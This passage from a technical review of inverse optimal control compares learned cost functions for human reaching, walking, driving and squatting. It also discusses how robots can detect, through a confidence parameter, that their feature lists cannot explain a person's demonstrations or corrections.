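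The eight candidate features were hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque, torque change, mechanical energy, the mass-weighted geodesic term, and effort, defined as the neural input to the muscles. For each person, a search adjusted nonnegative weights to match the planned finger paths to that person's average paths in position and curvature. The remaining error ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm. On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%, and for 15 of the 20 people the cost consisted almost entirely of these two. A feature's share of the cost can differ greatly from its weight. For one typical participant, the geodesic term had a sizeable weight but contributed less than 1% of the cost.

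To compare the mixture with its rivals, Berret and colleagues gave everyone the same weights, in a ratio of 10 to 1 between energy and joint acceleration. Of all the costs they compared, this one left the smallest area between predicted and recorded finger paths. It did not win on every measure:

| Cost | Average error in the end point | Curvature of the finger path |
|---|---|---|
| Joint acceleration or joint jerk | about 5 cm | Wrong direction from two of the five postures |
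| Energy and joint acceleration, 10 to 1 | about 8 cm | Close to the recordings |
| Energy | about 11 cm | Right direction, but too strong from the same two postures |

The mixture predicts the curvature well because its two component costs err in opposite directions. This would be expected if people trade energy against smoothness, but a single cost outside the tested set that favours moderately curved paths would fit just as well. The geodesic term, which has no weights to adjust, came fairly close, and Berret and colleagues ask whether the mixture's advantage justifies its extra complexity.

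The main comparison used no held-out motions, since the mixture was tested on the same movements that its ratio came from. In two smaller checks beyond this comparison, the mixture predicted reaches accurately when the planner was given their end points, and it did better than torque, torque change or effort alone in a test with two people and a horizontal bar.

Two participants touched widely scattered points on the bar, and their fitted costs contained no energy term. Their fitting errors were 6.1 and 6.2 cm, compared with an average of 3.4 cm for the other 18. Berret and colleagues conclude that these two were minimising something else. But the fit used each person's average movement, and an average over reaches to very different heights may not resemble any of the actual reaches.

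The ranking of costs also changes with the task. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016) compared a composite cost with a kinematic, a dynamic and an energetic one on another set of reaches. The average position errors were 5.5 cm for the composite, 6.2 cm for the kinematic cost, 11.4 cm for the dynamic cost and 15.5 cm for the energetic cost, which was one of the better single costs for pointing at a bar. The difference between the composite and the kinematic cost was not statistically significant. A small advantage for the composite would have meant little anyway, because a weighted sum includes each of its component costs as a special case and should never fit worse than any of them on the motions used to choose the weights. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* (2018) likewise notes that researchers have verified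 the classic reaching costs only in specific settings.

### Reaching next to another person

Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, tested predictions on held-out motions. They recorded ten pairs of people who stood shoulder to shoulder at a table and placed coloured balls on pegs. They reused the features from their earlier reaching study, which were 16 distances between the two bodies and several measures of smoothness, and added the distance from a resting posture. The two baseline costs had no posture feature and no learned weights. One contained only squared acceleration, and the other added the 16 distances, with all weights equal.

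The researchers ran two tests. In the first, they repeatedly learned from six of seven reaches to the same place and predicted the seventh. In the second, they learned from 73 varied reaches and predicted 20 others, all from the same three pairs. The score stretches two motions in time until they match as well as possible and then adds up the remaining distances, so lower is better:

| Test and measure | Acceleration only | Acceleration and distances, equal weights | Learned weights, all features |
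|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reaches, task space | 18.3 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Seven reaches, centres of the joints | 70.1 | 77.1 | 61.7 |
| 20 reaches, task space | 10.4 | 14.4 | 9.5 |
| 20 reaches, centres of the joints | 40.3 | 55.3 | 46.4 |

The learned cost predicted the task-space motion best in both tests. On the 20 varied reaches, however, it predicted the posture of the whole arm and trunk less accurately than acceleration alone. Mainprice and colleagues point out that these reaches were shorter, which makes a direct motion a good guess. The learned cost differs from the baselines in both its features and its use of learning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A fairer baseline would have used only acceleration and jerk, with learned weights.

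Adding the 16 distances at equal weight made every score worse than using acceleration alone, and learning gave no weight to the distance between the two wrists. The task forced the two people's hands close together, and the fit again left out every sampled motion that collided with the other person, so the lack of weight does not show that people do not mind touching each other.

In a harder test, Mainprice and colleagues replaced the human partner with a robot that moved between fixed places on the table. The usable recordings covered 2,120 reaches by 15 people. They kept the weights learned from pairs of humans, and the learned cost function predicted the reaches better than both alternatives in each of the eight runs. Its errors were largest in the first run, when people were still hesitating around the robot. The planner always heads for the goal, so it cannot predict hesitation with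 any choice of weights.

### Walking paths

In studies of walking, errors in the model of the body are easily mistaken for errors in the cost. In *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*, Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012) fitted a cost to 15 recorded paths of people walking to a porch. The cost had two terms, squared forward speed and squared turning rate, and only the ratio between them was unknown. The predicted paths did not match the recordings perfectly, which the researchers attribute to the unicycle model, which treats a walker as a point that can only move in the direction it faces. If someone sidesteps to line up with the porch, the model must represent this as a turn, and the fit may then put too little weight on turning. Adding features to the cost would not fix this, because the model would still be unable to sidestep.

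In *Generation of human walking paths*, Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti (2015) had seven people each walk to 144 targets, which combined 12 positions with 12 final directions. They used these roughly 1,000 paths to compare their own cost functions, based on energy and position relative to the target, with earlier ones. They scored each prediction by its discrete Fréchet distance from the recorded path. If one person walks along each path and neither may step backwards, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect them throughout. Unlike a comparison at equal times, it does not penalise a correct path for being walked at the wrong speed.

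The new costs were simpler and reproduced the paths significantly better, but Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a second change, describing paths by distance walked instead of by time. People followed similar paths at speeds from 0.61 to 1.69 m/s, so a model in time has to account for variation that has little to do with the route. Isolating the contribution of the new features would require comparing the old and new costs within the same description.

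A better fit can point to the wrong features. In the robustness study of bipedal walking, the researchers could tell that the weights on distractors were wrong only because they had simulated the walker and knew its cost. With recorded human gaits, the same result would have looked like evidence for the distractors.

In crowds, features also have to describe how people react to each other. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, added a feature that anticipates collisions and learned its weight from public recordings of crowds. Their predictions on separate test examples were better than those of a recent related method.

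### Adding a feature to a driving cost

Naumann and three colleagues addressed the choice of driving costs in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior* (2020). Researchers often test a new feature by learning a cost from recorded traffic with and without it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) did this for courtesy, which measures how much a manoeuvre inconveniences another driver. With the courtesy feature, the learned cost more accurately reproduced the behaviour of drivers in NGSIM, a collection of recorded American traffic.

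Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, ran the same kind of experiment with held-out data, learning from 917 lane changes and testing on 163, from two American highways and a German dataset. The baseline had five features: distance from the target lane, deviation from the speed of traffic, turning rate, and two penalties for a short time to collision, one for cars ahead and one for the car behind in the target lane. The extended cost added a second version of each collision penalty, multiplied by a factor that grows when the other car is hard to predict. They measured unpredictability by how far an existing model's forecasts over 0.2 seconds missed the car's real position.

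For a car that the model predicts perfectly, the factor is 1 and the new penalties duplicate the old ones. The extra features can therefore improve the fit only through differences in predictability. The errors below are average distances between planned and recorded positions, and traffic on the American highways gets denser from period 1 to period 3:

| Recording | Test error, five features | Test error, seven features | Gain in training | Gain in test |
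|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-80, period 1 | 3.21 m | 3.08 m | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| I-80, period 2 | 4.43 m | 4.38 m | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| I-80, period 3 | 3.63 m | 3.54 m | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| US-101, period 1 | 5.50 m | 4.85 m | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| US-101, period 2 | 6.12 m | 5.27 m | 31.0% | 13.9% |
| US-101, period 3 | 3.81 m | 3.51 m | 24.9% | 8.0% |
| Germany | 4.39 m | 4.13 m | 1.2% | 6.1% |

The average gain on test data was 5.86%. Without held-out lane changes, the new feature would have looked two to three times as useful in the last two periods on US-101. Still, the error fell in all seven test sets, which would be unlikely if the feature were irrelevant. The gains are small compared with the remaining errors of 3 to 5 metres, so most of these drivers' behaviour remains unexplained.

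The improvement also doesn't show what the drivers were responding to. A car that zigzags is hard to predict, but drivers may keep away from it because it moves sideways. Adding sideways speed as a competing feature would test whether unpredictability still helps. Another check would be to give each car the unpredictability score of some other car. If the improvement remained, it would come from the extra flexibility of the cost function and not from anything drivers notice.

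Testing a driver model on the same roads it was trained on gives little evidence of how it will perform in other traffic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) replicated a driver model learned by inverse reinforcement learning and found that it did not generalise to real-world traffic data. The study proposes testing such models at two levels, tactical (which manoeuvre a driver chooses) and operational (how the driver carries it out). An average position error mixes the two, so a model that changes lanes a second too late could score about the same over a short recording as one that wrongly stays in its lane.

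### Weights that change during a motion

All the costs so far keep their weights fixed throughout a motion. Lin, Bonnet and colleagues let the weights change over time in their 2016 paper *Human Motion Segmentation using Cost Weights Recovered from Inverse Optimal Control*, which used recordings of eight people doing about ten squats each. They moved a 0.6-second window along each recording in 0.2-second steps and fitted the weights of nine candidate features in each window with the residual method. The weight on the body's acceleration in space was high during the squats, and the weight on joint power (torque times joint velocity) during the rests. A simple threshold on the power weight separated movement from rest with 84% accuracy.

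In *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues used their recovery matrix and lengthened the window until it held enough data to determine the weights. Six people did 15 squats each, and the features were joint acceleration, jerk and power. During a squat, nearly all the weight was on acceleration. Between squats, the weights were roughly 0.6 on acceleration and 0.4 on power. Changes in the weights identified the phases with at least 90% accuracy for every participant, while the older method averaged 82% on the same data. To validate the weights, the researchers averaged them over one squat by one participant and used the averages to plan that same squat. The planned motion fitted the recording well, but this was not a held-out test.

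Such results suggest that people change their aim when they finish a squat, but a missing feature could produce the same pattern. In the cup example, suppose someone carries cups past the table all afternoon with the same weights throughout, and a laptop stands in the way on some trips. If the feature list contains only effort and the table, and the fit allows negative weights, the table gets a weight of 0 on trips without the laptop and −2/3 on trips with it. A threshold between these values would sort the trips perfectly, but every detected change of aim would be false. Accurate segmentation therefore shows that the fitted weights carry information about the situation, but not that the person's priorities have changed.

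The squat data contain signs of missing features. Lin and colleagues rejected 21% of their shortest windows because no weights satisfied the optimality conditions well enough, and they rejected 75% of windows lasting 1.6 seconds. They suggest that either their list lacks some cost terms or the cost changes too fast for the window. Jin and colleagues required a singular-value ratio of at least 100 for a simulated arm with known features, but they lowered the threshold to 6 for people because their chosen features were imperfect.

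The high weight on power at rest may also be an artifact of the residual method. When someone stands nearly still, joint velocity is close to zero, and so are squared power and its gradients. The method may therefore give power a high weight because the power term adds little to the residual, even if the person is not trying to save power.

Weights that change over time also make a cost very flexible. In the study by Lin and colleagues, a two-second squat yields about ten windows, each with eight free ratios between weights, for a total of about 80 fitted numbers. They describe the motion with only about 90 numbers, which are the angle, velocity and acceleration of three joints at five points per second. They also fixed position, velocity and acceleration at the start, middle and end of every window, which left the planned motion little room to deviate. Reproduction errors of a few thousandths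 of a radian are therefore weak evidence for the features.

Several experiments could distinguish a change of aim from a missing feature. The most direct is to add a plausible feature, such as balance for squats, and check whether one constant set of weights now predicts held-out repetitions as well as the changing weights do. Another is to change the scene and the instructions independently. If the weights shift when someone moves the laptop but the task stays the same, a feature is probably missing. A change of aim becomes the better explanation if the experimenter asks people to save energy and the weights shift in the direction the instruction implies. A third test is whether phases learned from slow, shallow squats also predict fast, deep ones, which would show that the phases describe more than one recording.

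Adding many candidate features at once increases the amount of data needed to determine the weights. In the simulated arm, going from two features to six raised the required stretch of data from 236 to 506 time steps, in phases that lasted only 1,000. Jin and colleagues warn that with still more candidates, the required stretch can exceed the length of the phase, and the method then fails.

### From the best prediction to what people minimise

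The best argument for reading a fitted cost as a person's real objective is that it predicts motion under new conditions. Weights learned from pairs of people predicted how people reach around a robot better than both simple baselines did, and a list of memorised motions would not have predicted this. Mainprice and colleagues also compared their cost with a statistical model that recognises the type of reach from its beginning and then predicts the average motion of that type. Even when given 30% of each test motion, the statistical model had about twice the task-space error of the learned cost.

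Compactness is another argument for the cost, since one ratio between energy and joint acceleration described the main features of reaches by 20 people from five postures. That would be a surprising coincidence if neither quantity mattered. The case is stronger when a cost also accounts for measurements not used in the fit. Berret and colleagues cite their earlier paper, *The Inactivation Principle*, which found that muscle activity patterns during vertical pointing were consistent with minimising mechanical energy.

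However, these comparisons test only the listed candidates. Mainprice and colleagues accept that if the true criterion is missing from the list, the result does not show what people minimise, and they aim only for useful predictions. Berret and colleagues acknowledge that a theory that lets the brain combine any costs as the task requires could explain almost everything and might be impossible to refute. They therefore propose a narrower theory in which energy and smoothness remain as costs of the body, while goals such as accuracy vary with the task. This theory could be refuted, for instance if energy disappeared from the fit in another unconstrained task.

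Correlated features can also substitute for each other. In the first squat study, the acceleration of the body in space had most of the weight during movement. The second study did not include that feature, and joint acceleration received the weight instead. The studies recorded different people, so the comparison is not controlled, but their results lead to different accounts of what people minimise in a squat. Berret and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming only that people optimise some form of joint smoothness, because joint acceleration and joint jerk are too similar to tell apart.

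The reaching data support the claim that, in quick, unconstrained pointing, people trade off saving energy against avoiding abrupt changes in joint speed. The data do not show that the brain computes these two integrals, and they are even weaker evidence about why someone prefers one spot on the bar. Berret and colleagues suggest that vision may partly influence that choice. All eight of their candidates described the movement of the arm, so if a participant aimed at eye level because they had been looking there before closing their eyes, the fit could only have attributed this to energy, smoothness or another property of the movement.

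## Detecting that a feature is missing

Keeping a probability for every candidate weighting instead of a single best guess is a common safeguard against wrong weights, but it doesn't help when a feature is missing. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weighting by the probability that the weighting gives to the demonstration, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The division preserves the ranking of the weightings but discards how badly they all fit the demonstration.

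Suppose the learner in the cup example has only the effort and table features and considers two weightings, all effort and all table, with β fixed at 20. The person, who wants room beside the laptop, passes at y = 0.55. If only effort counted, this path would be about 180,000 times less probable than the straight one. If only the table counted, it would be many orders of magnitude less probable still. The learner therefore becomes practically certain that the person cares only about effort.

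*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same failure in a simulated arm that an operator steers with a keyboard. The program was given two goals and estimated which one the operator was heading for, so that it could help. When the arm followed an optimal path to a third goal, the estimated probability of one of the two known goals quickly rose to 1. Under a scheme that shares control according to this probability, the operator would have lost all influence over the arm.

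### Estimating confidence along with the weights

The remedy was first used to predict how people walk. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a quadcopter around a person and used how rational the person appeared under a model to judge how well the model described them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) applied the idea to people who correct a robot arm by pushing it, and Bobu and colleagues extended it to full demonstrations in 2020. Most methods fix the confidence parameter β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights.

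For demonstrations, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate weightings. Each of the three cup features gets a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, and scaling every combination to length one leaves 19 different weightings.
2. Pair each weighting with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and give all 171 pairs the same starting probability.
3. After each demonstration ξ, update the joint belief b by the rule b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β).
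4. Find the most probable β for each weighting. If it is below a threshold for every weighting, conclude that the features cannot explain the person's behaviour.

The fixed length makes values of β comparable between weightings.

A large β makes a demonstration more probable if it has a low cost under some weighting, but extremely improbable if it has a high cost under all of them. In the second case, the best explanation is a β near zero, which makes all motions about equally probable whatever the weights. The belief therefore concentrates at low β and stays spread out over the weightings.

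In the cup problem, where y is the only unknown, the most likely β for a given weighting is

β̂ = 1 / (2 × excess cost),

where the excess cost is how much more the demonstrated path costs than the cheapest one (with several demonstrations, their average excess). For the path at y = 0.55, β̂ is 0.83 with all weight on effort and 0.21 with all weight on the table. After the designer adds the laptop feature, the person's true weights, scaled to length one, give a β̂ of 94.

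No single threshold on β works for every problem, because β depends on the features' units and, when the cost is a plain sum over steps, on the sampling rate. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations. The projection test for feature sets also requires choosing an acceptable error, but it measures the error as a distance between motions.

### Twelve people demonstrate

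Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate the cup-carrying task on the seven-joint arm. The robot always had the same three features (speed, table and laptop), but the instructions varied:

| Instruction | Feature in the list? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weights in 10 of 12 | Right weights, β about 1 |
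| Keep away from your body | No | Low β, no weighting preferred | The same, more strongly |
| Keep away from your body, standing elsewhere | No | High β on the laptop weight for some, low β for others | Low β, laptop weight slightly ahead |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | Several weightings favoured in the example shown | Right weights, fairly high β |

The method works as intended in the first two rows. But in the first row, a good single demonstration gave a β of about 100, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered it to about 1 because two people had passed too close to the laptop. Two poor demonstrations moved β halfway down its logarithmic scale, which makes a threshold on β hard to set.

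In the third row, keeping the cup away from the body sometimes also kept it away from the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's demonstrations went straight past the laptop, and β stayed low.

The last row is harder to classify. The optimal motion lowers the cup to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. Bobu and colleagues count the unclear result as a limitation because the feature was in the list. It could also be a correct warning that the formula does not match what people mean by keeping a cup close to the table.

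### How much of a push was necessary

A person who pushes a moving robot arm expects it to react at once, but updating a grid of weights and confidence values is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate the confidence β without using the weights. They assume that the person first decides which feature values the corrected motion should have, then pushes only as hard as needed to achieve them.

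Let u be the torques of the push, k their number (seven for this arm) and λ the weight on the person's effort. Let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. All pushes that lead to the same feature values have the same feature cost, so this cost cancels. The approximate probability of the observed push is then proportional to

β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

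Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

In an invented example, λ = 1, the push has size 5, and the robot's only feature is the cup's distance to the table. If the person pushes almost straight down, a push of size 4.8 might have lowered the cup just as far. The difference of squares is 25 − 23.04 = 1.96, so β̂ = 7/3.92, or about 1.8. If the person pushes mostly sideways, a push of size 1.4 would have been enough. The difference is 23.04 and β̂ is about 0.15, which suggests that the person wanted something other than a lower cup.

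A weakness of the estimator is that it measures wasted effort in absolute terms. A light sideways nudge of size 1, of which 0.28 was necessary, gives a β̂ of 3.8, more than twice the value for the hard push in the right direction, even though the nudge is aimed as badly as the hard sideways push.

Bobu and colleagues do not compare β̂ with a fixed threshold here. They collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded which values of β̂ occurred when the robot had the relevant feature and when it did not. From these distributions and the observed feature change, the robot calculates a probability p that its features explain a new push. It then updates the weights by

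θ_new = θ − α p (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)),

where α is a step size. The ordinary method always uses p = 1. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates β̂ separately for each feature.

Twelve other people provided the calibration pushes by adjusting the cup's height, its distance from their body or its angle while the arm followed a fixed path. The researchers then computed β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the relevant feature was present (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for pushes that no listed feature explained, and for explained pushes it varied widely with how well people pushed. A difference between averages does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push, and the researchers report no error rate. Unexplained pushes still changed the listed features noticeably, and the ordinary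 method learns from these accidental changes.

### Keeping the cup upright

Suppose the robot carries the cup at a tilt, and its only feature is distance to the table. The person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright, and the push also changes the cup's height. The ordinary method treats the change in height as intended and adjusts the table weight. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, repeated corrections like this produced a noisy, oscillating path. When the robot estimated β, its confidence was low immediately, the table weight changed much less and the path stayed smooth. The robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

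A user study with 12 participants tested this on the real arm. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the desired motion beforehand so that differences in preference would not affect the results. They measured the gap between the feature values of the desired and actual motions, and how far the weights moved during learning.

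When the feature was missing, estimating β significantly reduced both the gap (p = 0.001) and how far the weights moved (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. With 12 participants, this result cannot rule out that the cautious method sometimes ignores a valid correction. The test was also favourable, since the calibration data came from similar pushes on the same arm.

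In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This result is plausible because neither method can satisfy a preference for which the robot has no feature.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Low confidence, meaning a small β̂, may only mean that the demonstrator is clumsy. Suppose one person always passes at y = 0.5 to avoid the laptop. Another cares only about effort but steers so badly that the paths scatter around the straight line with a standard deviation of 0.5. With effort as the only feature, the excess cost averages 0.5 for both, so β̂ is 1 for both. The first person always deviates to the same side, which suggests a missing feature, but β̂ does not depend on the direction of the error. A designer should therefore look at the deviations themselves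 as well as at β̂. Even a consistent deviation might be a habit of movement rather than a preference.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator with a known goal could appear to be pursuing a new one. Bobu and colleagues concede the more general problem that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human error.

The opposite failure is a missing feature that goes undetected. In the cup example, this happens when negative weights let the learner wrongly attribute the detour to dislike of the table. For the path at y = 0.55, those false weights, (1, −2/3) scaled to length one, give a confidence estimate β̂ of 180, compared with 94 for the true weights and the complete feature list. The estimate is higher for the false weights because their cost rises more slowly around the lowest-cost path, so the same deviation of 0.05 adds less cost.

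A larger family of costs is more likely to contain one that fits the demonstrations by accident. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) notes that the features limit what a robot can learn even when a neural network combines them. Replacing the weighted sum with a network over the same features can therefore improve the fit, and so remove the sign that a feature is missing, without adding what the person cares about.

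Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem of detecting misspecification in expressive families. They propose using more, and more varied, data. A different wrong cost may fit each demonstration, but eventually no single cost in the family fits them all.

The cup problem shows this. Suppose someone removes the laptop and the person then passes at y = 0.05, almost straight. With both demonstrations together, β̂ stays below 6 for every weighting of effort and table, including negative weights. With the laptop feature included, the true weights give a β̂ of 113. But this answer depends on someone knowing which parts of the scene to vary, and Bobu and colleagues say more work is needed on how to ask people for diverse input.

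### Missing, misplaced or poorly taught

A feature can also be present but wrong. A robot that learned "distance to the laptop" from examples where the laptop never moved may have learned distance to a spot on the table. When the laptop moves, confidence drops as it would if the feature were missing. Teaching the robot another laptop feature each time this happens would fill its list with near-duplicates.

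*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for this case. After an unexplained push, the robot shifts both the planned and the corrected path back by the distance the object has moved, then recalculates the confidence for each feature. If a feature explains the shifted push, the robot attaches that feature to the moved object. If none does, a feature is missing and the robot asks the person for data.

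In one simulation, a robot arm had learned a laptop feature and a vase feature before the laptop moved. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero on both the planned and the corrected path, so neither could explain the correction. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot correctly linked the laptop feature to the laptop.

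This is one worked example with two objects, and it assumes that people correct one feature at a time. The test could also give the wrong result if someone pushes the arm away from a puddle next to the laptop's new position, because the shifted laptop feature may explain the push equally well. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell a faulty feature list from a wrong model of human behaviour.

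*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for listed features that people neglected while demonstrating. The method replaces the single β with one value for each feature. A feature should vary much more between demonstrations when someone neglects it than when they control it carefully. To decide how much variation suggests neglect, the method simulates demonstrators who optimise the feature and others who ignore it. High variance could also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot names it and asks for new demonstrations.

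In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the robot learned better rewards when it named the neglected feature than when it asked for more demonstrations without guidance. Much of the advantage came from the learning rule, which gave the named feature more influence in the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same rule to every condition, the differences were no longer significant. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature itself.

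*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses the diagnosis to choose which pairs of motions a person should compare. If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it discards what the demonstrations showed about that feature's weight and has to learn it again from the person's answers. Both methods need a list of candidate features, because a robot cannot measure the variance of a quantity it does not compute.

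### From an alarm to a repair

Low confidence (β) under every weighting indicates that the robot's features do not explain the person's behavior, but it does not identify what is missing. β could be equally low whether the person cares about the cup's angle, their face or a puddle.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask, while an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and continue. Dismissing the correction protects the weights the robot has already learned, but it is a poor response when the person is pushing the arm away from their face. Even if a robot learns nothing from an unexplained push, it should at least treat the push as a reason to slow down or stop.

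The robot can also hand over control. In the keyboard study, Zurek and colleagues gave the operator full control whenever β̂ for the most likely goal was 1 or less. Eleven people steered to a goal and performed a pouring task, both unknown to the robot. They made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a method that kept helping towards the nearest known goal. They did about as well as with no assistance, which is the best that detection alone can achieve when the robot does not know the task.

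To go further, the robot needs information from outside its feature list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when the robot's confidence falls below a threshold, it stops adjusting its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes the missing feature instead. The simulations in that paper test whether the list is complete by comparing the robot's motion with the demonstration on the true features, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have.

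If the robot instead adds features until β rises above the threshold, it may stop too early. For example, if effort were the only feature in the cup problem, adding the table feature with a negative weight would raise β̂ from 0.83 to 180, and the search would end without considering the laptop.

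## Nonlinear and neural network costs

Adding features one at a time works only if someone proposes the right one. Another approach is to learn the cost's formula as well as its weights. Some methods learn a nonlinear function of hand-designed features. Others start from the robot's raw state, such as joint positions or camera images, and learn the features too.

### Nonlinear functions of given features

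In the nonlinear version of their method, Levine and Koltun represent the reward as a Gaussian process, a smooth function built from its values at a set of points. The points are the feature values along the demonstrated paths, and learning sets the reward at each of them. Apart from a small noise term, the reward at feature values φ is

r(φ) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(φ, φ⁽ⁱ⁾),  with k(φ, φ′) = a exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ (φⱼ − φ′ⱼ)²),

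where φ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th point and the coefficients αᵢ make the function take the learned values at the points. Each λⱼ controls how quickly the reward can change with feature j, and a λⱼ of zero removes that feature's influence. The fit includes a penalty on Σⱼ log(1 + λⱼ), which pushes the λ of unhelpful features towards zero.

A linear cost needed squared speed as an extra feature to represent a preference for 0.5 m/s, but a Gaussian process does not. With λ = 50 and a single point at 0.5 m/s whose learned reward is 1, the reward falls to 0.11 at 0.2 and 0.8 m/s and is practically zero at 1.5 and 3 m/s. The function returns to zero wherever there are no points nearby, so the near-zero rewards at 1.5 and 3 m/s are a result of the formula and not evidence that the person is indifferent between those speeds.

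Levine and Koltun tested the linear and nonlinear versions on a simulated arm with two links. The true reward had a peak in the middle of the workspace, four pits around it, and a penalty on squared torque. In one condition, the features were squared torque and a grid of 25 Gaussian bumps, which can add up to the true reward. In the other, the two coordinates of the hand replaced the bumps, and only the nonlinear version learned the reward. A weighted sum of two coordinates is a plane, so it is highest at the edge of the arm's reach and cannot peak in the middle.

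A grid is a workable substitute in two dimensions, where 25 bumps give five per side. The same spacing takes 125 bumps in three dimensions and 15,625 in the six dimensions of a hand's full pose. When a suitable grid is available, though, the linear version needs fewer demonstrations, as Levine and Koltun found in a task where a point moves across a plane. The Gaussian process has to learn from data what the designer would otherwise have written into the features. The designer's choice of hand coordinates also helped, because the true reward depended on the hand's position.

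The same nonlinear method learned three driving styles from 13-second demonstrations in a simulator. The features were speed, deviation from the lane centre, and the bumps around other cars. Levine and Koltun planned new paths with each learned reward and compared them with held-out human demonstrations from the same starting states:

| Style | Path | Average speed | Time close behind other cars | Time close in front |
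|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

Levine and Koltun call the two sets of statistics similar, which is fair for the aggressive driver's speed but less so for the tailgater. The learned tailgater drives 15% slower than the human and never gets in front of another car. Perhaps the human followed one car for a while, overtook it and closed in on the next. The features describe only the current moment, so no function of them can make following a car less attractive the longer it lasts.

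If two states have equal feature values, every function of those features gives them the same cost. A nonlinear function can, however, distinguish trajectories whose features differ from step to step but have equal totals. Moving at 0.2 m/s for half the time and 0.8 m/s for the other half gives the same total as a steady 0.5 m/s, but the Gaussian process above assigns the steady motion a lower cost.

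A nonlinear function can also hide a missing feature. With only effort and the table as features, it can fit the detour around the laptop exactly, which nonnegative weights could not. For instance,

(√table − 1.5)²

is lowest when the cup passes 1.5 units from the table's edge, which happens at y = 0.5. The formula describes someone with a favourite distance from tables. After the laptop is removed, it still predicts 0.5, although the person goes straight. After the table moves back to y = −2, it predicts −0.5, on the opposite side of the laptop from the person's path.

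### Three forms of cost on ten driving features

With a neural network in place of the weighted sum, learning can still maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. For any differentiable cost C, the gradient of the log likelihood is

E[∂C/∂θ] − (average of ∂C/∂θ over the demonstrations).

For a linear cost, ∂C/∂θ is Φ, so the gradient of the log likelihood is the difference between predicted and demonstrated features. For a neural network, θ consists of thousands of connection weights, and the log likelihood is generally no longer concave, so a zero gradient can mark a local maximum that is not global. Matching the averages of ∂C/∂θ also no longer guarantees that the learner does as well as the demonstrator, because that guarantee requires the true cost to be a weighted sum of the matched quantities.

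Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, compared three forms of cost on 44,000 four-second recordings of highway driving. All three used the same ten hand-written features. Two measure the distance to a goal point along and across the road. The others are the distance to the lane centre, the differences from the speed limit and from the lane's direction, the sizes of the acceleration and the steering, the change in each since the previous step, and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The errors below are distances in metres between predicted and recorded positions:

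| Cost | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.637 |
| Network applied at each time step | 0.237 | 0.379 | 0.607 |
| Network applied to the whole trajectory | 0.234 | 0.372 | 0.572 |

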